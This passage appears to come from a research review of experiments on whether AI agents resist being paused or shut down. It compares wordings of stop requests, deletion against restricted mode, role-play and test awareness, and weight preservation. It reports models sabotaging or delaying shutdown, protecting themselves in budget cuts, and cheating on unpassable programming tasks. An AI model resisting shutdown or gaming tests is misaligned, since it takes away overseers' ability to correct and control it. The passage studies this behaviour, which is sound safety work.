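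With the signature check available, models resisted least when the request said that the task had been cancelled. This fits an agent that resists in order to finish its task, since it has nothing to gain by resisting once the task is cancelled. It also fits an agent that follows its latest instructions, because a cancellation removes the conflict between finishing and stopping. By contrast, Kimi K3 sometimes took a warning that the budget was almost used up as a reason to hurry, even though the message told it to stop at once.

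### Is a permanent stop resisted more?

None of Biyani and colleagues' six wordings specifies whether the agent will resume, but Palisade compared a stop of unstated length with a permanent one. Zhang and colleagues report that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased sabotage in models that already resisted. The increase may have been modest because the models already assumed the stop was permanent, or because either kind of stop would have left the task unfinished.

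Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives the clearest result on what an agent stands to lose. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse a decision against them in 26% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In matched scenarios, the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's settings and data.

| What the agent did | Permanent deletion, no backup | Restricted mode |
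|---|---|---|
| Resisted, and the intended step did not happen | 24% | 12% |
| Resisted, citing its own fate | 10% | 3% |
| Resisted, citing the task | 12% | 12% |

Unlike a paused agent, the restricted agent could keep working under supervision, so the comparison combines how long the loss lasts with how severe it is. The effect also varied by model, with resistance that blocked the intended step falling by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and hardly changing for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

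*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that threats to an agent's existence had less effect. Its agents could complete a task by taking a shortcut that broke a rule, but they rarely did. Making the shortcut more useful increased rule-breaking more than warnings about the agent's survival did.

None of these experiments compares a pause with a known end to an otherwise identical permanent stop. They also measure how often a model resists, not how much it would give up to resist, so a fall from 24% to 12% doesn't mean that restriction is half as bad for the model as deletion. To estimate how much a model would give up to avoid a pause, a researcher would have to make resistance lower the model's score by varying amounts and find the amount at which it stops resisting.

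### The task, the role and the test

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether someone else could cover the agent's work. When someone could, the share of episodes in which the agent resisted and cited the task fell from 12% to about 6%, while the share in which it resisted and cited its own fate stayed the same. Similarly, the lorry robot loses nothing from a pause if a person keeps loading in its place.

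In another comparison, agents had to tag the services that should survive a budget cut. They wrongly protected an ordinary tool in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. On its own, the second figure might have looked like evidence of a survival instinct.

Models may sometimes be playing a role when they resist being stopped. Ozer and Nti gave models written dilemmas in which they could take an improper shortcut. The models took it in 1 of 700 cases when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.8-27B's private reasoning kept returning to its assigned goal. The researchers think this looks more like playing a part than protecting itself.

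The scenario can also lead a model to resist. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a study of 16 models. In that study, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so resistance might have been ordinary problem-solving.

Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to be the main cause of resistance. In its reasoning, Kimi K3 identified Zhang and colleagues' scenarios as probable tests in 95% of episodes, yet it resisted in 29%. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. But models may still behave differently when they believe a stop is real.

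### Discounting and resistance in the same model

None of these studies measures both discounting and resistance to being stopped in the same model. Ozer and Nti come closest. They gave the models from their discounting test programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, sometimes with a threat of shutdown. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated, in 68% of attempts without added pressure and 67% with the threat. However, cheating was a way to pass the task, and the models had no opportunity to resist the shutdown itself.

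*Utility Engineering* measured how language models discount the future and how willing they are to have their values changed. Larger models discounted more hyperbolically and were less willing to have their preferences reversed. The second result is about having preferences changed rather than being paused, and both trends may simply come from greater capability.

Questionnaire answers can't substitute for observing behaviour either. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 of Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, but it cheated on 86% of the programming tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) likewise found that preferences measured by standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how models played three games about shared resources. The paper's method uses a model's play to estimate both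 its discount factor and the chance that it looks only one step ahead. Without the second estimate, a model that fails to plan could look like one that gives no weight to the future.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity as it ran, which multiplied its odds of choosing long-term options by up to about 3.4. A researcher could make the same change in an agent and see whether it became easier to pause.

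### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model again. Anthropic said it did this partly to reduce shutdown avoidance, because some Claude models had acted harmfully in tests when they faced replacement.

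A retired model whose weights are preserved may be run again, so its retirement could be a pause of unknown length. How much this reassures an agent depends on how patient it is and how likely it thinks a restart is. Suppose it expects a 1% chance each year that someone will run it again with the same goals. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, it would consider retirement 92% as bad as deletion, but if it discounts by 0.1% a year, the figure falls to 9%.

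Preserving the model also does little for an agent that wants to finish tonight's repair, because the repair will be out of date if someone runs the model again in ten years. Arranging for the work to continue might help more. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, resistance blocked the intended step in 24% of episodes without such an arrangement and in about 16% with one.
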